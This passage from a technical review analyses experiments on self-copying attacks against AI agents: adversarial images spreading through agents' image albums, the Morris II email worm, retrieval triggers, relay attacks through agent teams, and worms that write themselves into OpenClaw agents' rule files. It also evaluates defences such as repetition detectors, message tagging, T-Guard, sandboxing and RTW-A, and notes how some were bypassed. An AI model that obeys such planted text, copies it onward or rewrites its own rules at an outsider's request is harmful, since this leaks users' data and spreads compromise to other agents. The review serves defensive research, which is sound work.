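The attack also worked on populations running the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 or InstructBLIP, another open model. Gu and colleagues then ran LLaVA-1.5 on half of the agents and InstructBLIP on the other half, and one image infected nearly all of both groups.

A mixed population therefore doesn't protect against an attacker who can optimise the image against every model in it. The experiment doesn't test whether an image built for LLaVA-1.5 alone would have infected the InstructBLIP agents. Even if it hadn't, those agents could still have passed the image on, because all the agents used the same retriever.

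In another test, the target output was a function call, which is structured text that a program can read as an instruction to use a tool. Nearly all agents produced it before round 24. The function was a placeholder, so the experiment shows that the image can spread a command but not that an agent's software would carry it out.

That last step can fail in practice. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, point out that web agents process a page before the model sees it and process the model's output before the browser acts. Most image attacks target only the model, so a successful attack on the model does not establish control of the browser. Their own attack accounts for the processing before and after the model. An attacker who wanted spreading images to trigger real tools would have to do the same for each kind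 of agent software in the population.

### Carriers that stopped producing the output

Some attacks failed when the changes to the image were smaller and chat diversity was high. Gu and colleagues examined three failures with a four-pixel border. Infection rose very slowly in one, rose and then dropped suddenly in another, and stayed low throughout in the third.

To find the cause, they measured β and α in each round. β was the rate at which carriers retrieved the image when they questioned clean partners, and α was that rate multiplied by the rate at which the model produced the target text after seeing the image. In all three failures β stayed high while α was low, so the model must have often failed to produce the target text even when the image was retrieved. The image kept spreading from album to album, and carriers increasingly outnumbered infected agents.

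The researchers suggest that the agents' conversations became less like the chats used to build the image. A four-pixel border apparently left enough freedom to make the image's retrieval reliable, but too little to control the model's output under unfamiliar chat histories. Since the output depended on recent chats, an agent that carried the image but had stopped producing the target text might start again after its history changed.

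Many of the outputs were close to the target. One replaced an insult with a different one, and another added an unrelated question about the colour of the sky. Gu and colleagues measured the resemblance with BLEU, which compares wording and equals 1 for identical texts. At round 31, the three failures averaged 0.83, 0.58 and 0.63. When the researchers counted every output scoring above 0.5 as harmful, the attacks looked considerably more successful.

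Whether exact matching is too strict depends on the attacker's goal. An abusive message with one word changed is still abusive, so exact matching understates the harm when the target output is an abusive message. It suits function calls better, because an extra sentence or a wrong name may stop the software from reading the call.

Some attackers may want the agents that carry an image to behave normally. *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) describes an altered image that stays in a chat's context and changes the model's behaviour only when the conversation turns to a chosen topic. The attacker posts the image online to reach many people, and agents don't forward it to one another. If agents did forward such an image, it could spread through a population's albums before any agent produced suspicious output.

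### The million-agent run

In *Agent Smith*, Gu and colleagues simulated an adversarial image spreading among 1,048,576 agents. To save computation, they planted copies of the image in 1,024 albums, so one in every 1,024 agents carried it at the start. Nearly all the agents were infected within 27 to 31 rounds. The experiment therefore started with more carriers than the attack described in the paper's opening figure, where the attacker gives the image to one randomly selected agent. The paper's title claims that a single image can jailbreak one million agents.

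They also ran two smaller populations with the same starting share of carriers. Each run used only one target text.

| Agents | Initial carriers | Current infection, round 22 |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 16 | 95.0% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 96.0% |
| 1,048,576 | 1,024 | 96.2% |

The results are almost the same because, under random pairing, the course of a large outbreak depends on the starting share of carriers and hardly at all on the number of agents. The million-agent run therefore adds little to the results from 16,384 agents, although its 32 rounds took nearly a month on eight high-end graphics processors.

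Starting from one carrier instead of 1,024 would have taken longer. With β close to 1, the number of carriers grows by about half in each early round, so going from one carrier to 1,024 takes about 17 rounds. Adding these to the measured 27 to 31 rounds gives about 44 to 48 for a million agents. That is still fast, but it is a projection, since the runs that started from one carrier had 256 and 1,024 agents.

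### Access to the agents' models

For every result above, the attacker had the internal parameters of both the retriever and the answering model, as well as sample chats generated by the same prompts as the test chats. Every plan was a response to a request to choose a picture, so the plans were probably similar, which makes them easier for one hub to match. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a hub became much less effective when the sample queries came from a different source. Plans from agents doing varied work would presumably be harder to match than plans from agents discussing their albums.

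The main simulations also gave every agent the same answering model. Ma and colleagues kept this arrangement when they reran the exchange with 128 agents and added tests on newer models such as InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL. They acknowledge that sharing a model makes the population more vulnerable.

Attacks on computer-use agents provide better evidence on how much shared models matter. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked agents that operate a Windows computer by looking at screenshots. They hid the adversarial changes in a patch covering about one seventh of the screen, either in the desktop background or in a social media post. The agents ran Llama 3.2 Vision, a newer open model than LLaVA-1.5, and the attacker had access to its parameters.

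A patch built for one task and one screenshot failed completely on other screens. Patches optimised on 12 tasks and 12 screens at once made the model write the exact malicious program every time on new tasks and screens when it always chose its most likely next token. When the model sampled tokens according to their probabilities, the patches succeeded 75–90% of the time.

Gu and colleagues had their models always pick the most likely next token rather than sample, which favours an attacker who needs an exact output. If a model gives each of ten target tokens a probability of 0.9, it reproduces the whole text every time with this method, but only about 35% of the time when it samples. Products that sample would probably have fewer infected agents than the simulations did. Sampling should have a smaller effect on the number of carriers, because it affects retrieval only through the wording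 of the plan.

Aichberger and colleagues also optimised one patch for three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision, and it worked on all three in at least nine of ten attempts. The patch failed on a fourth version from the same family, which they had left out of the optimisation. This is consistent with Gu and colleagues' attack, which succeeded in a mixed population when the attacker had both models. It also suggests that running different models across agents could limit infection if the attacker had access to only some of them.

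#### Attacks without access

Black-box attacks on image memories have been more successful, but they have an easier goal, which is to change what an image appears to show rather than force an exact text. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* reports an attack built on three public versions of CLIP and tested against five memory systems, including a commercially deployed one. It succeeded in 61.6% of cases when the conversation around the image described the real scene, and in 58.4% when the image introduced a new topic. An attempt counted as a success if the agent retrieved the altered image and gave a reply close enough in meaning to the false content.

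*Visual Inception* (2026) tests an attack on agents that recommend products or content, using images an ordinary user could upload. The attack's success rate averaged 81.2% on the encoders used to build the images and 68.8% on other encoders. The memory in this test did not change during the attack, whereas an agent's album changes during an outbreak.

Both results are much better than those for general hubs, which almost completely failed to transfer to unrelated encoders in Zhang and colleagues' tests. This is probably because an image aimed at one subject needs to resemble only that subject, while a general hub depends on exactly where a particular encoder places the average query. But, like a topic hub, such an image can spread only among agents that often search for its subject.

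Since β depends on retrieval, an attacker who knows the retriever but not the answering models could still spread an image among agents by optimising it for a public encoder. The image would create carriers, but the attacker could not expect a precise output from them.

### Automatic sharing and small albums

If agents shared images less often than in Gu and colleagues' exchange, an outbreak would slow but would not necessarily stop. Suppose agents attach an image to only one question in five and treat all images alike. A carrier then sends the adversarial image a fifth as often, but new images also arrive a fifth as often, so the adversarial image stays in the album five times as long.

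When agents share images less often, a carrier sends the adversarial image less often but also keeps it longer, and the two effects cancel out. If the retriever selects the image with probability r, and albums hold B images, a carrier sends it about rB times before losing it. With r = 0.9 and ten-image albums, that is nine times, however often agents share. The same holds if recipients save only some of the images they receive. To stop the outbreak, agents would have to send or save the adversarial image about nine times less readily than ordinary images. A model that judged whether a picture was relevant before sending it might be this selective. Deleting images after a fixed time would also help, because infrequent sharing would no longer keep the adversarial image in albums longer.

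Gu and colleagues tested albums of at most ten images, but a real assistant may store thousands. If an image in a very large store ranked first for only one plan in ten, the number of carriers could still grow by about 5% per round at first, because carriers would keep the image for so long. The number would double about every 14 rounds, compared with less than two rounds when β is close to 1, leaving much more time to find and remove the image.

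Replacing the retriever may matter more than enlarging the store. Shereen and colleagues' page images nearly always ranked first among 1,000 pages when the retriever used CLIP, but never when it used either of two newer encoders.

#### Images that agents share by choice

Aichberger and colleagues propose a way for an image to spread without automatic forwarding. If the malicious program made an agent like or share the post containing the patch, other users' agents could encounter the post in their feeds and do the same. They compare this spread to a computer worm but did not test it. Their experiments used other malicious actions, and the tests with unfamiliar feeds assumed that the post containing the patch appeared first.

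The platform's feed, rather than a similarity search, would decide which agents saw such an image. The image would spread only if it made each new agent produce a working command to share it, so copying would depend on the agent's behaviour. In Gu and colleagues' simulations, many agents carried the image without acting on it, but here the same failures would stop the image from spreading further.

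Aichberger and colleagues argue that even a success rate of one in a million could compromise hundreds of computers if these agents had hundreds of millions of users. This is reasonable for an image that the attacker distributes widely or that people share themselves. But an image that relies on agents to share it keeps spreading only if each compromised agent compromises more than one other on average. At a success rate of one in a million, more than a million other agents would have to see each share.

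## Experiments with text that copies itself through retrieval and messages

When an agent forwards an image, its software duplicates the file, so each copy is identical unless something resizes or compresses it. To forward text, the agent's model usually has to write it out again. Each time, the model may shorten, reword or omit the text, which can damage it or stop it from spreading.

If a model writes a working copy with probability s each time, the item survives n hops along a single chain with probability sⁿ.

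| Hops | Survival at 95% per hop | Survival at 80% per hop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% |
| 2 | 90% | 64% |
| 3 | 86% | 51% |
| 4 | 81% | 41% |
| 5 | 77% | 33% |

A single chain is the hardest case for the attacker, because one failure ends it. In a population, each carrier can send many messages. If each hop succeeds 80% of the time, a carrier that retrieves the item while writing to three clean agents creates 2.4 new carriers on average, so the outbreak grows even though most five-hop chains break.

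A damaged copy that has lost its harmful instruction but kept the instruction to copy itself still creates carriers, agents that pass the text on. If the copying instruction is missing instead, the text can still make the next agent misbehave, but it doesn't spread any further.

### Morris II in an email assistant

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built a text that copies itself and named it Morris II, after a worm that spread across the internet in 1988. To avoid releasing a worm, they tested it on an email assistant they had written. The assistant stores every email its user sends or receives. When the user wants a draft, it retrieves the stored emails most similar to the request and gives them to a language model as background.

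The attacker only has to send one email, which contains instructions for the model. If the assistant later retrieves that email while drafting another, the instructions direct the model to add private details from the other retrieved emails to the draft, along with a copy of the hostile text. If the model follows them and the user sends the draft, the recipient's assistant stores the hostile text and can repeat the process when it retrieves it.

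The model writes the email but doesn't set the recipient, so the private details go to the victim's usual correspondents, not the attacker. The paper's title describes such worms as "zero-click", meaning victims don't have to click on anything malicious. But someone who reads a draft before sending it could see the private details, and probably the copied text too.

#### Retrieval from small mailboxes

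Cohen and colleagues gave their assistant real emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. They picked 20 employees at random and took 50 sent and 50 received emails from each, then added the hostile email to every mailbox.

The researchers tried five harmless openings for the hostile email, each 63 words long. The assistant was retrieving 70% of the mailbox in this comparison, so a randomly chosen email would be included 70% of the time. With the best opening, a Wikipedia paragraph about Enron, the assistant retrieved the hostile email 77.1% of the time, only slightly more often than chance. With a general greeting, it did so 19.5% of the time, far less often than chance.

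The retrieval rate also depended on the embedding model. When the assistant retrieved 60% of the mailbox, it found the email with the Wikipedia opening 57.1% of the time using a Google model, and between 19.9% and 34.7% of the time using three versions of an open model called GTE. All of these rates are below the 60% expected if emails were retrieved at random.

The main result has the same weakness. With 20 emails retrieved, the assistant found the hostile email, copied it exactly and leaked at least one private detail in about 20% of cases when replying to an email or expanding a draft. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the worm would reach a new assistant about once every five emails. But 20 emails were a fifth of the mailbox, so random retrieval would have given about the same result. If the mailbox held 10,000 emails, the 20 retrieved would rarely include the hostile one. The success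 rate was lower when the assistant wrote a new email from a subject line alone, because the subjects did not mention Enron.

Retrieving more emails makes the assistant more likely to pick up the hostile one, but it also makes the model more likely to confuse their contents. In a test where the model had to return only email addresses, its F1 score fell from 0.78 with 10 emails to 0.58 with 100, and it invented more addresses.

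#### Copying over twenty hops

Cohen and colleagues measured copying separately by putting the hostile email into the model's input at every hop. They arranged the 20 employees in 50 random orders and used each output as the next employee's incoming email. They counted a copy as successful only if the hostile text matched exactly, so they may have missed altered copies that would still have worked.

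With Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, copying and leaking together succeeded more than 90% of the time up to the 11th hop, whether the model received 10 emails or 100, which implies at least 99% success per hop. By the 20th hop, the rate had fallen to between 40% and 80%, depending on the number of emails. A constant 99% per hop would have kept the rate at 82%, so copying must have become less reliable later in the chain. Cohen and colleagues attribute the decline to randomness in the model's output, but randomness alone would not explain why the decline sped up.

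Results varied widely between models. In tests with 10 emails, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed close to 100%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to 64% at the 20th hop. These models date from 2024, but the newer GPT-5.6 Luna also copied text over several hops in *Share-Borne AI Virus*.

A real population would mix models that copy well with others that don't. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) uses made-up rates to show why testing each kind of agent alone could be misleading. In its example, a carrier in either of two groups creates, on average, fewer than one new carrier within its own group. Transmission between the groups still raises the overall growth factor to 1.092, which is enough for the item to keep spreading.

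### Detecting the copy in the output

Since Morris II has to reproduce its own text, Cohen and colleagues built a guardrail, "Virtual Donkey", that detects repetition. It compares each draft with every email in the model's input, using three standard measures of overlapping wording. It passes the highest score on each measure to a small classifier, which warns the user if the draft looks like a copy. The check needs no extra call to a language model, so it is fast and takes little compute.

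The researchers collected 10,000 drafts, half of them written with the hostile email in the input, and kept 30% for testing. With the threshold set to catch every copy, the guardrail flagged 1.5% of clean drafts. One of its three measures, METEOR, which counts partial matches, had a false alarm rate of 1.2% on its own, so the other two added nothing at this setting.

They also tested the guardrail on material it had not been trained on. The scores below are the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen hostile draft as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The ranges cover different combinations of the three measures.

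| What changed from training | AUC |
|---|---|
| Harmful instruction | 0.99–1.00 |
| Text used to make the model obey | 0.96–1.00 |
| Email collection | 0.79–0.97 |

The guardrail was weakest on a new collection of emails, so an operator would probably have to retrain it on the organisation's own mail. Cohen and colleagues did not test it against attackers who know how it works. Such an attacker could have the model reword or encode the text at every hop to reduce the overlap, though each change could also stop the text from copying itself.

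They also considered storing only emails from known senders. This could keep out the attacker's first email, but later copies would come from colleagues whose assistants already carried the text.

Marinelli (2025), in *Responsible Development of Offensive AI*, reproduced the attack on Falcon3, an open model released in December 2024. He reports no infection rates, so the reproduction can't confirm how quickly the text would spread. In a plot of email embeddings, the hostile text sat among ordinary messages, which suggests that a search for unusual embeddings could miss it. The model's internal activity looked normal until the final block of the network, where it differed clearly from the activity for an ordinary email. A detector could be based on this difference, but Marinelli compared only a few inputs. He also criticises the Virtual Donkey for not handling adaptive attacks or encoded text.

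### Shared and separate message histories

Agents in a team may not need to copy a hostile text if their software already shows it to all of them. Lee and Tiwari tested this in *Prompt Infection* (2024) with teams in which the first agent read an email, PDF or web page and the others refined its output in turn. The agents ran OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The comparison attack told the first agent to say something that the second agent might take as an instruction, but it did not copy itself. When agents had separate message histories and saw only part of what earlier agents had written, this attack rarely compromised more than two agents. The self-copying text could spread to more agents, but its success rate was about 20% lower than with a shared history, because a single agent that failed to copy it ended the attack.

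When agents shared a history, the self-copying text had a smaller advantage on GPT-4o, where its success rate was about 14% higher than the simpler attack's. The simpler attack was about 8% better on average at stealing data in teams of more than three agents. Lee and Tiwari suggest that copying the text added to the work of agents that already had to find, pass on and send out the data.

They conclude that GPT-4o resists attacks better than GPT-3.5 but is more dangerous once compromised. The evidence for better resistance is weak. They report that GPT-4o ignored 66% of the self-copying attacks and GPT-3.5 only 9%, but these figures come from a breakdown of why attacks failed. The percentages seem to be shares of failed attacks, so they don't show how often each model resisted. GPT-3.5 did produce more incomplete copies, which may protect a team of agents that uses a weaker model.

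#### Getting a text retrieved by inflating its importance

Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, starting with one compromised agent. The infection reached every agent after 4.7 turns on average in a town of 10, and after about 11 in a town of 50. The time grew more slowly than the population, as the model of random contact predicts.

The agents retrieved the three memories that ranked highest on relevance, recency and importance. A language model rated importance from 1 to 10. GPT-4o gave the hostile text an average of 1.94, and the text stopped spreading after about three turns. When the researchers added a sentence telling the rating model to give the highest score, the average rose to 10.00 and the text spread through the town. Retrieving a memory also made it count as recent, so the agents were more likely to retrieve it again.

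The added sentence gives the text some of the advantage of a hub by raising the importance score that a language model assigns to it, whereas a hub's advantage comes from where an encoder places it. A retriever that calculated importance without a language model would remove this weakness, though the text could still be optimised for relevance.

#### Labelling messages from other agents

As a defence, Lee and Tiwari labelled each message with the agent that wrote it. The labels alone reduced the attack's success rate by only 5%, as models still obeyed other agents' messages despite them.

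Tagging worked much better when combined with other defences. Adding an instruction never to change the user's request reduced attack success to 3%. Tagging stopped every attack when combined with marking, which inserts a special symbol into messages to distinguish agents' text from users'.

Marking alone also stopped every attack at first, but the attacks' success rate rose to 76% after the researchers adapted the hostile text. This is a reason for caution about the combined defence, because they do not report a similar effort to defeat marking and tagging together. They also acknowledge that automatically generated attacks might get past tagging. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), a more recent paper on multi-agent systems, argues against relying on defences of this kind. It points to adaptive attacks that get past filters more than 85% of the time, and recommends controls in the system's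 architecture that a prompt can't change.

### Separating retrieval from action

Morris II's weak retrieval leaves open whether a better-designed text could rank at the top in a large store. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* addresses this question by dividing a hostile text into a short trigger, which makes the retriever select the text, and instructions for the model. To find a trigger, the attacker samples short token sequences, keeps those that bring the text closest to a chosen question, and then samples similar ones. The attacker needs the embedding model's outputs but not its parameters, and the search costs as little as $0.21 per question with a commercial service.

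A trigger of about ten tokens usually put the text among the first five results, even in collections of millions of documents. The retriever never selected the text without a trigger. The size of the collection mattered less than how well its genuine documents answered the question, because the hostile text had to outrank those documents.

The trigger and the hostile text can also be built largely independently. A trigger made for one hostile text raised other texts' similarity to the same question from about −0.1 to as high as 0.76. Triggers transferred less reliably between embedding models. Those built on a small Qwen model worked on OpenAI's model for only 10% of questions, while those built on OpenAI's model worked for 74% on average across the models tested.

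The researchers then tested a self-copying email on the mailbox of one Enron employee. They used ten questions the employee might ask and planted one email for each. Emails that began with the opening text from Morris II were effectively never retrieved. The assistant retrieved only five emails, so an email that ranked no better than average had little chance.

| Model | How the hostile email reached the model | Retrieved in top five | Sent a phishing link | Sent the copying instructions |
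|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Supplied directly | – | 77% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | Repeated the user's question | 56% | 38% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | Trigger | 100% | 66% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Trigger and question | 100% | 84% | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini | Supplied directly | – | 87% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | Repeated the user's question | 63% | 51% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | Trigger | 100% | 64% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | Trigger and question | 100% | 74% | 64% |

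Once retrieval was reliable, copying became the main obstacle to spread on GPT-4o. In the best case for the attacker, GPT-4o sent the phishing link 84% of the time but included the copying instructions only 18% of the time. Most of the affected emails could therefore harm their recipients without creating another carrier. At that 18% rate, a carrier would have to retrieve the text for about six emails to clean agents to create one new carrier on average, compared with fewer than two at GPT-4o mini's rate of 64%.

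Even these rates may overstate how far the text would spread, because the test covers only one hop. It checks whether the outgoing email contains the copying instructions, but not whether it also contains the trigger, without which the next retriever probably wouldn't retrieve it. An email that kept the trigger would still match mainly the question the attacker built it for, and the next user might never ask that question.

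Rewording users' questions reduced retrieval of the hostile text by less than 10% on most collections, and attackers who optimised for several wordings recovered the loss. Filtering out unnatural text also failed, because repeating the hostile text made it look more predictable than genuine documents. The researchers did not test retrieval that combines embeddings with keyword search, or systems that rerank the results.

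Passing a task between agents can also hide warning signs. In another test, the researchers tried to make agents run a script that stole private files. Their trigger-based attacks succeeded 2–4% of the time on a single GPT-4o agent and 72–80% of the time on a GPT-4o team. They suggest that the agent running the code received only a request from another agent, not the suspicious email that led to it. They also changed the hostile text for the team, so using a team may not explain all of the increase.

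### Sending instructions along a planned route

An attacker who wants to reach one particular agent doesn't need text that spreads to every agent. In *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, Liang and colleagues plan a route through a team of agents and nest each agent's instruction inside the previous agent's. Each agent follows its own instruction and passes on the rest. The text is used up along the route instead of copying itself indefinitely, so this is a relay rather than self-propagation.

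The attacker first has to discover the route. Liang and colleagues did this by asking the team about its members and their contacts, and they reconstructed the agents and connections with an average F1 score of 0.94. The relay then succeeded in 40–78% of attempts across three agent frameworks, five network layouts and three models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Success rates for sending the instructions everywhere without knowing the layout were mostly about 20% for harmless actions and less than 10% for harmful ones. A self-copying text that knows nothing about the next agent may have similarly low success rates.

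#### Images at the entrance, text inside

The attack could begin with a document or a web page containing visible instructions. For web pages, Liang and colleagues adjusted the size and position of the element holding the instructions to make the agent more likely to notice it. On average, the document compromised the first agent in about 81% of attempts and the web page in about 71%.

Only the first agent receives the picture, which it reads and writes out as text instructions, so any loss after the first hop in the relay is a loss of text.

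On average across all tests, about 76% of attempts compromised the first agent and 58% achieved the final goal. The agents' layout affected the average success rate, which was 64% in a star (where one central agent relays messages), but 54% in a chain and 51% in a mesh, where messages passed through more agents that could reword or reject them.

The relay also worked in 17 of 20 scenarios on two widely used applications, one for research and one for financial trading. Two of the three failures happened because the application wrote the hostile content to an output file that no agent read again. In the third, the application turned the input into a table of numbers, which left little room for instructions.

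#### T-Guard

T-Guard, a defence by Liang and colleagues, first compares what an entry agent saw with what it wrote. A mismatch lowers the trust scores of that agent and the agents that depend on it. T-Guard then restricts agents with low scores, for example by stopping them from changing files or contacting other agents. It can also update its rules as it detects new attacks.

The first check caught 95–98% of attacks through documents and 91–93% of those through images, with false alarm rates between 2.5% and 4.9%. Liang and colleagues report that the full system blocked 94.8% of attacks, but this figure includes attacks that would have failed anyway. About 48% of attacks succeeded without T-Guard and 5.2% succeeded with it, so T-Guard prevented about 89% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. With T-Guard, the system handled 8.2% fewer requests under normal load, a moderate reduction.

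The researchers tested T-Guard with one framework and one model. They report no test against an attacker who tries to keep the entry agent's output consistent with its input.

### Which results apply to images

The first version of the Morris II paper covered images as well as text. *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* (Schneier, 2024) reproduces its abstract, which lists LLaVA, a model that reads images, among the three models tested. The later retrieval and 20-hop experiments used only text.

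The findings about retrieval and unread output files apply to both kinds of item. Retrieving more items at once also makes either kind more likely to reach the model.

The decline over repeated hops mostly does not apply to forwarded images, because the software copies them. GPT-4o's low copying rate would therefore offer little protection in Gu and colleagues' exchange, though it would matter for an image that had to induce each agent to share it.

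Text has an advantage over an altered image when the attacker must both get content retrieved and control the agent that reads it, because the attacker can add a trigger without rewriting the instructions. Text can also carry different instructions for different agents, as in the relay.

Some of the defences also carry over to images better than others. The Virtual Donkey compares written output with written input, so it would not detect an image attached by the software. Comparing image files instead would flag every ordinary forwarded picture. Tagging could show an agent who sent an image, but the experiments do not show whether a text label can counteract altered pixels. T-Guard's comparison might catch an image that makes an agent write something unrelated to the picture, but it would have nothing to detect if the agent carrying the image behaved normally. Restricting what agents can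 send or do depends less on the type of item, and it becomes more important with released agent software, which later work such as *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) studies.

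## Tests on released agent software and the record of real incidents

The text experiments used email assistants and agent towns that researchers had written themselves. Since 2025, several groups have attacked agent software that people already use, working on isolated machines or their own accounts. None of these attacks spread among real users.

### A text worm on OpenClaw

*AgentWorm*, which first appeared in March 2026 as *ClawWorm*, describes an attack on the plain-text files in which an OpenClaw agent keeps its operating rules. OpenClaw loads these files into the model's input at the start of every session. Once an agent has added the attacker's text to its rules, the text no longer depends on being retrieved, which was the weak point of Morris II.

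The researchers ran several copies of OpenClaw on one computer, linked only by a simulated chat channel. They infected the first agent by hand and measured what the next agent did. The text could arrive through a link to a web page, through an add-on skill, or directly in a message, and it carried one of three harmful tasks: collecting information about the computer, wasting its resources, or fetching new instructions from the attacker. They tested each combination 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials.

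A trial succeeded only if the second agent wrote the text into its rules, carried out the harmful task after a restart, and then included the text in its reply to a routine message. This happened in 63% of trials.

| Model | Web page | Add-on skill | Direct message | All routes | All routes, first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% | 54% |
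| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% | 48% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% | 46% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% | 22% |

The 63% figure is for an infected agent that could make up to three attempts, each lasting up to eight turns of conversation. The first attempt alone succeeded in about 46% of trials. On a real channel, other messages would divide the model's attention, and a person might notice one agent repeatedly asking another to change its rules.

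Attacks through add-on skills succeeded most often, at 82% across the five models. But the researchers had installed the skill packages beforehand, so this figure doesn't account for the chance that the public marketplace's malware scan would reject a package.

The results for Kimi-K2.5 show why carriers and infected agents need separate counts. The agent wrote the text into its rules in 65% of trials, passed it on in 55%, and carried out the harmful task in 48%, but did all three in only 40%. In about 15% of trials, it passed the text on but did not complete both of the other steps. *AgentWorm* projects spread from the 40% figure. Using 55% instead would raise the number of new carriers per carrier from 2.0 to 2.75.

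#### Restarts and hops

In all 90 further trials, text that an agent had saved to its rules was still there after five restarts. Agents carried out the harmful task after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route. Nobody inspected or reset the files during the test, so the result doesn't show how long the text would last if the owner checked the files.

The researchers also ran 30 chains of agents for each route, stopping at five hops.

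| Route | Mean chain length | Success per hop |
|---|---|---|
| Add-on skill | 4.8 hops | 96% |
| Web page | 4.1 hops | 86% |
| Direct message | 3.0 hops | 74% |

Direct messages were the least effective route because a model had to write the text out again at every hop, and the instructions became vaguer. On the other two routes, agents passed on only a link or a recommendation, and each new agent fetched an identical copy. This resembles the automatic forwarding of image files in Gu and colleagues' simulations. Defenders could stop new infections by either of these routes by removing the single page or skill package that agents fetch.

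The two columns are slightly inconsistent. A constant 74% success rate per hop would give a mean chain of about 2.2 hops, not 3.0, and the other two routes have the same kind of gap. Most failures may have come late in the chains, or the researchers may have counted the first infection as part of the chain.

#### A second agent program

The researchers tried the skill route on Hermes Agent, a separately developed program, to check whether the weakness was specific to OpenClaw. Hermes's scanner blocked the original attacks every time. It let rewritten versions through, and these succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the same route and model on OpenClaw. Hermes loads the full text of a skill only when the agent needs it, which also reduced the success rate.

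### What stopped the worm

The researchers first tried adding security instructions to the agents' own files, copied from advice that OpenClaw users share. They tested each level of advice in 180 trials on four models. Without these instructions, the attack succeeded 65% of the time on these models. General advice to be cautious reduced this to 55%, and telling the agent to treat outside content as data reduced it to 53%, a difference small enough to be chance. Explicitly banning the agent from changing its own files at outsiders' request lowered the success rate to 37%. The ban often failed because the model read both the ban and the attacker's text in the same file and followed the attacker's more specific steps.

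Restricting the commands an agent could run stopped every harmful task and reduced the overall success rate to zero. But agents still saved the text in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%, because OpenClaw writes files through a separate tool. The text would therefore still have spread throughout the agent population.

Only sandboxing stopped the text from being saved and passed on, and it reduced every measure of the attack to zero. OpenClaw can run an agent's tools inside a temporary container, so changes to the rules disappear when the session ends. The researchers did not measure how much useful work an agent loses when it can't keep changes to its files. They tested whether the agent passed the text on in a fresh channel, and this test may miss an agent that repeats a message it has just read.

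Few users seem to have turned sandboxing on. The researchers found 104 OpenClaw configuration files on GitHub and could read 82, none of which enabled the sandbox. Most of the backup files did control who could log in, but this doesn't help when hostile text arrives through a channel the agent already reads. Only 14 of the files came from active deployments, so the true rate of sandboxing among such deployments could still be as high as about 23%. People who publish their settings may also be unusual.

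The researchers reported the weaknesses to OpenClaw's developers before submitting the paper. They tested a version from March 2026, so later versions may behave differently.

### Spread between different agent programs

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, from May 2026, reports worms spreading between three different agent programs. The paper calls them Frameworks A, B and C while their developers work on fixes. The researchers wrote a tool that reads a program's source code and looks for files whose contents can reach the model, and it found 31 across the three programs.

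In 26 of these, the contents reach the model as part of a user's request, and in the other five as background instructions. Models followed hostile text more readily when it arrived as part of a request. The study describes compliance only as "high" and "lower", so the size of the difference is unknown.

The attack used files in which agents keep notes on scheduled tasks. After an agent saved the hostile text there, its next scheduled task loaded the text and sent it to a shared channel, with no further action by the attacker or a user. The text infected a chain of three agents in each program, and the same attack, unchanged, also infected a three-agent chain that crossed from one program to another.

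These results are hard to interpret because the study doesn't report the number of trials. Its 100% compliance rate for both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, over single and multiple hops, could come from three attempts or three hundred. Both models are also well behind current ones. The researchers expect that an outbreak could reach every connected agent within minutes if scheduled tasks run often, but they give no measured times.

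One result from Framework A is relevant to the sandbox test in *AgentWorm*. An agent that could not write files did not keep the hostile text but could still pass it on. Preventing agents from saving the text may therefore stop it from surviving a restart but not from spreading during a session. An agent that could write files but not send messages kept the text without spreading it.

### Keeping stored text from coming back

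The same study proposes a defence called RTW-A, which acts on the order of events. Its authors describe a persistent worm as a sequence of three steps:

$$W(f,t_w)\;\rightarrow\;R(f,t_r)\;\rightarrow\;A(t_a),\qquad t_w<t_r<t_a$$

An agent writes hostile content to a file, the program later loads the file where the model can read it, and the agent then takes a risky action, such as sending a message or changing a saved file. Each step may be an ordinary, permitted action. RTW-A is designed to break this sequence.

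Suppose an agent reads a stranger's message on Monday and saves a summary in its task list. On Tuesday, a scheduled task loads the list, and the agent posts a message to another channel. A filter that checks only new messages could miss the attack, because nothing new arrives on Tuesday. RTW-A would mark the task list as untrusted on Monday, since the agent wrote it after reading outside content. On Tuesday, it would keep the list from the model while the agent could send messages. A simple program could still check the list's format, since that wouldn't show the text to the model.

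A second rule would apply if the agent tried to forward the stranger's message immediately on Monday. After an agent reads untrusted content, RTW-A blocks risky actions or asks for approval, while still allowing work such as summarising. Two further rules protect particular files. One prevents the agent from making any change to its own operating rules, and would have blocked the central step of *AgentWorm*. The other puts new memories into a separate store, and allows only short entries in a fixed format to move from there into the memory that the agent loads automatically.

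The authors prove that no worm can complete the sequence under RTW-A. The proof follows almost directly from its assumptions. It assumes that the software detects every relevant file access and every risky action, keeps its labels across restarts, and treats everything an agent writes after reading untrusted content as untrusted. These conditions are hard to meet in a real product. The proof also assumes that the software refuses risky actions, but the working policy lets a user approve them, so a user who approved a hostile message would break the guarantee.

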